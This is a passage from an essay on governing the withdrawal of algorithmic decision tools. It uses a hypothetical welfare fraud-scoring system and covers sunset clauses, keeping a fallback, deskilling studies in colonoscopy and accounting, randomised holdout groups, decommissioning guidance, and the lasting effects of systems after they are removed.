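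Expiry can also threaten things that almost everybody wants to keep. The Texas Comptroller recounts that in 2009 the state legislature failed to pass the sunset bill for the transport department and had to hold a special session to save it. The more essential a system is, the more leverage its renewal gives to someone who wants something else. In 2017 the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, used the need to renew the state medical board, which licenses doctors, to press for a special session on unrelated bills.

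The legal scholar Jacob Gersen acknowledges this "political dark side" but concludes that temporary laws should be the rule in certain well-specified areas. A rough calculation supports using them selectively. Suppose 100 systems come up for renewal, where each good one is worth €1 million a year and each harmful one does €2 million of net harm. Suppose also that expiry ends three-quarters of the harmful systems, but mistakenly ends one in ten of the good ones.

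If 20 of the 100 systems are harmful, expiry ends 15 of them and 8 good ones, a net gain of €22 million a year. If only 4 are harmful, it ends 3 of them and nearly 10 good ones, a net loss of about €3.6 million a year. Expiry dates therefore suit new systems that make serious decisions about people and have little evidence behind them, but not a spelling checker or a medical warning system that has already passed several good trials.

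Officials can reduce the damage from mistakes by making expiry gradual. For example, the welfare office could stop scoring new claims on the end date but finish the investigations already under way, much as Texas gives its agencies a year to wind up. The council could also vote on renewal six months before that date, so that a failed bill leaves time for another. These precautions work only if the office can do its job without the tool. If nobody there remembers how to investigate a tip-off, the council will probably renew the tool whatever the audit finds.

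## Keeping the practical ability to go back

Suppose the council lets the fraud tool's authorisation lapse, and the tool stops scoring claims on a Friday. On Monday somebody has to choose which households to investigate, but most of the people who knew how to work from tip-offs have left. The payments system requires a score for every claim and holds up claims without one. The vendor keeps three years of old scores on its servers, and nobody can list the households whose payments the office stopped because of those scores. The council had the legal power to end the tool, but within a week somebody will probably propose switching it back on.

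### What the office has to keep

The office can prevent most of this with fairly little effort if it acts while the tool is still running. It needs some staff who can choose cases without the tool, and the only way to check that they still can is to have them do it. The office could, for example, switch the tool off for a week each year, which would also show which other systems fail without the tool's score.

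Between rehearsals, the office should keep a list of every system that uses the score, noting who looks after each one and what it does when no score arrives. The list is easiest to maintain if teams add to it whenever they connect something new. The US Defense Department missed its own deadline for removing Claude because the model was built into several systems.

The contract should let the office leave on reasonable notice without a penalty. It should entitle the office to its data, including past scores and the thresholds in force at the time, in a format that other software can read. It should also fix a price for the vendor's help with the move. The office should ask for these terms before signing, while several vendors are competing, because afterwards the vendor has little reason to make leaving easy.

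Finally, the office needs a record of every decision that a score influenced. If the tool turns out to have been wrong about, say, people with two part-time jobs, the office can then find those people without waiting for them to complain.

### What happens to people's skills

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a Finnish IT services company that had used software for over a decade to calculate the depreciation of fixed assets and fill in the tax forms. In 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting system that returned much of this work to the accountants to do by hand. One had forgotten how to do it, and another had never learned.

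They had not even known everything the old software did. When the company chose features for the new system, it left out what people called a "luxury feature", which turned out to be a necessary step in the accounts. Nobody noticed the step was missing until the balance sheet stopped matching. A rehearsal might have caught this, but a map of dependent systems would not have, because staff can't list a function they have never heard of.

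The accountants recovered by taking courses, writing manuals and buying advice from the old software's vendor. They also copied the software's tax form into a spreadsheet and checked their new calculations against old records, which they could still open in the discontinued program. A contract that ends all access on the last day would prevent such checks. Only three of the people interviewed had worked with both systems, so the study cannot show how common such trouble is. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) returns to the same case and describes how both workers and managers could overlook the loss of skill.

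Better measurements exist for doctors. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, where the AI was on some days and off others. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% during the three months after. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

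Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than the AI might have influenced the result. Workload may be one of them, since the study counted 795 examinations before the AI arrived and 1,382 afterwards, including those done with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall.

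A Norwegian trial came closer to a real withdrawal. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 doctors' work before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table gives the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
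|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after removal differed significantly from its results before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. That would be good news for anyone planning a withdrawal. But the figures for the experienced doctors are also compatible with a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill.

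*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a third study, describes the study's results as reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues note that detection without AI held up over the study's three years, but that practice might again have masked a loss. Sánchez (2026) reviewed AI and clinical reasoning in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concluded that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such losses are.

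*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the "skilling effect" as the difference in results between people who lose an algorithm after using it repeatedly and people who never had one. This is the quantity that matters most here, but the Polish and Norwegian studies could not measure it because all of their doctors used the AI.

The doctors also went on examining every patient themselves, whereas the Finnish software had taken over the whole calculation. People may lose the most skill where they stop doing a task altogether. In the welfare office, investigators still interview households and check documents, so they should remain good at that. The skill most at risk is judging which tip-offs deserve a case.

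### Keeping harm visible

An office that can go back still needs to know when to do so. A public register helps by telling people that a system exists, what it decides and where to complain. It should also record when and why each system ended, which the American federal inventory does not. The register does little for claimants who never check it, so letters about stopped payments should also name the system.

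Complaints become more informative when somebody pools them. If 30 cities use the same tool and each receives four complaints a year about the same fault, every city sees a few isolated mistakes. An ombudsman who receives all 120 is more likely to see a pattern.

An independent auditor can look for harm that nobody has complained about, but has to check more than accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients. It uses a model to pick the ones likely to live longest, and the model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But those tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped, they die earlier, and the model's predictions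 still look accurate. Conversely, if doctors successfully treat the patients whom a model flags, its predictions look worse, and an auditor might recommend withdrawing a model that was saving lives.

The most direct way to see what a system does is to leave some randomly chosen people out of it. Suppose a benefits agency receives 200,000 claims a year and uses a tool to decide which applicants must send extra documents. It handles a random 10% of claims, or 20,000, without the tool. At the end of the year it counts the applicants who gave up even though tax records show they were entitled to the money. (Counting everybody who gave up would include fraudsters whom the tool had scared off.)

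| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20,000 | 180,000 |
| Entitled applicants who gave up | 1,000 | 10,800 |
| Share | 5% | 6% |

The tool therefore causes about 1,800 people a year to lose money they were entitled to. Allowing for chance, the true figure is probably between 1,200 and 2,400.

Complaints would not have shown this. If one in every 100 people who give up complains, the agency would receive about 100 complaints a year without the tool and 118 with its present arrangement, a rise that could easily be chance. Reading the complaints would not help either, because five of every six entitled applicants who gave up under the tool would have done so anyway, and none of the six can know whether they would have given up without it.

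If only 1% of claims were left out, the plausible range for the tool's effect would run from almost nothing to 2 percentage points, which is too wide to settle an argument. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, analyse the trade-off in choosing the group's size for medical risk scores, where everyone in the group goes without a score that might have helped them. They argue that leaving some patients out is often more ethical than the alternatives, which expose everybody to a score that has become inaccurate. Choosing a new group each year would keep the same people from going without a score every time.

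With a 10% group, the welfare office would give up about $150,000 of the tool's extra $1.5 million a year, and about 100 honest households would be spared having their payments stopped. The group would also give investigators about 80 tip-off cases a year to keep them in practice. Some investigators should work only on these cases. The Polish doctors who used AI on some days found less on the days they worked without it. If investigators are similar, having people who normally rely on the tool handle the tip-offs would make the old method look worse than it was.

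### Guidance on switching a system off

Official guidance on withdrawal is brief. In its AI Risk Management Framework, the US standards body NIST asks organisations to keep an inventory of their AI systems and to have procedures for phasing them out safely. It also asks them to assign responsibility for deactivating systems whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use", a provision reproduced in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). NIST's supporting notes, copied on the website myctrl.tools, list reasons to deactivate a system, such as risks above the organisation's tolerance or faults it lacks the capacity to fix, and mention backup systems.

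The suggestions in NIST's *AI RMF Playbook* are voluntary, and NIST plans to update them after revising the framework. An organisation that sets its own risk tolerance can usually decide that a profitable system falls within it. The welfare tool might not trigger the provision on intended use, because it finds as much fraud and cuts off as many honest households as the vendor forecast.

Australia's government has a technical standard with a separate stage for retirement. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission* covers planning, carrying out and documenting the shutdown of the whole production system, including parts that the agency will reuse.

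Frimpong proposes a much more demanding protocol of 13 steps, each with evidence that an auditor could check. The table applies some of these steps to the welfare office.

| Step | What the office might have to produce |
|---|---|
| Freeze the record of decisions | Every score, alert and stopped payment, with dates |
| Audit the data | A list of household files that still contain a score |
| Look for leftover routines | The instructions to staff from before and after the tool |
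| Check skills | Investigators' results when working from tip-offs alone |
| Provide redress | A way to challenge past decisions, and a report on the outcomes |
| Assign responsibility | The name of the officer in charge of what remains |

Nobody has yet tested the protocol in a real withdrawal. Frimpong also doubts that many organisations would adopt it voluntarily, since they would have to record evidence that others could use against them. The proposed solution is for regulators or large buyers to require it, with some legal protection for honest reports, as in aviation.

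A protocol that begins at withdrawal also makes withdrawing a system more work, and an owner can avoid all 13 steps by keeping a bad system. It would be better to require the record of decisions, the data audit and the skills check every year that a system is in use, so that an owner who ends it has little extra to do.

### What removal leaves behind

Even a careful shutdown does not undo what a system has already done. In *The Algorithmic Imprint*, Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) give that name to the effects that outlast an algorithm. They studied how the 2020 A-level grading algorithm affected students in Bangladesh, where students also take the British exams. The exam boards soon replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' assessments, but students kept the algorithm's grade where it was higher, so some of its results are still on their certificates.

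After three years, the welfare office's tool would have left 4,800 honest households with a fraud investigation on file. If a housing officer later treats that record as a warning sign, the tool will still be affecting those households after the office has deleted the tool. The office could correct the files only if it knows which investigations began with a score.

A new model trained on data from an old tool can also reproduce the old tool's biases. Suppose the office trains a new model on the 1,200 frauds it confirmed while using the old one. All of them come from the kinds of household that the old tool ranked highly, so the new model will tend to rank the same kinds highly. In medicine, old data can have the opposite effect. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, so fewer of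 them fall ill. A new model trained on the results would underestimate the danger to similar women. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose leaving some people out of the original system, mainly because data from them would be less distorted.

Routines that remain after a tool is withdrawn can do more harm than data. If managers have become used to 2,000 investigations a year and keep that target, investigators will have to pursue tip-offs they would once have thrown away, and might wrongly stop more households than the tool did. Arkansas kept the broader routine of standardised assessment when it replaced its home-care algorithm with another such assessment instead of returning to nurses' judgement.

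### When a fallback is not worth its cost

Like insurance, a fallback can be too expensive. Suppose the welfare office had to stop its tool with no fallback and recovered nothing for a year while it trained investigators. It would lose the $1.5 million that tip-offs used to bring in and spend $500,000 on hiring. Keeping a small team in practice through the 10% comparison group costs $150,000 a year. If that team could prevent half of the $2 million loss, the comparison group would pay for itself only if the chance of having to stop the tool in any year was above 15%.

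A director might reasonably decline on those figures, but the calculation covers only the office's budget. Without a fallback, the office is likely to keep the tool even after learning that it does more harm than good, and each additional year of use stops payments to another 1,000 honest households. The comparison group is also how the office would learn of the harm.

In medicine, practising without AI can harm patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. A hospital that does 5,000 colonoscopies a year and switches the AI off for 10% of them would therefore miss adenomas in about 40 more patients. If the AI is unavailable for other reasons in 5% of examinations, and doctors who are out of practice detect adenomas in 6 percentage points fewer patients, their lack of practice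 would lead them to miss adenomas in about 15 more patients. The hospital should keep the AI on unless it sees a serious chance of losing it permanently. For doctors like the experienced Norwegians, who found no more with AI than without it, practising without AI does patients no harm, though there is less reason to buy the AI.

Other systems need no fallback because a substitute is easy to find or people can manage without one for a while. An office that loses its spelling checker can buy another, and one that loses a program for summarising meetings can take notes. Where staff could relearn a task in a few weeks and nobody would suffer in the meantime, good manuals are probably enough. The Finnish company's accounting manager valued the knowledge his staff had regained but thought profit margins in accounting were too thin to keep doing the work by hand.
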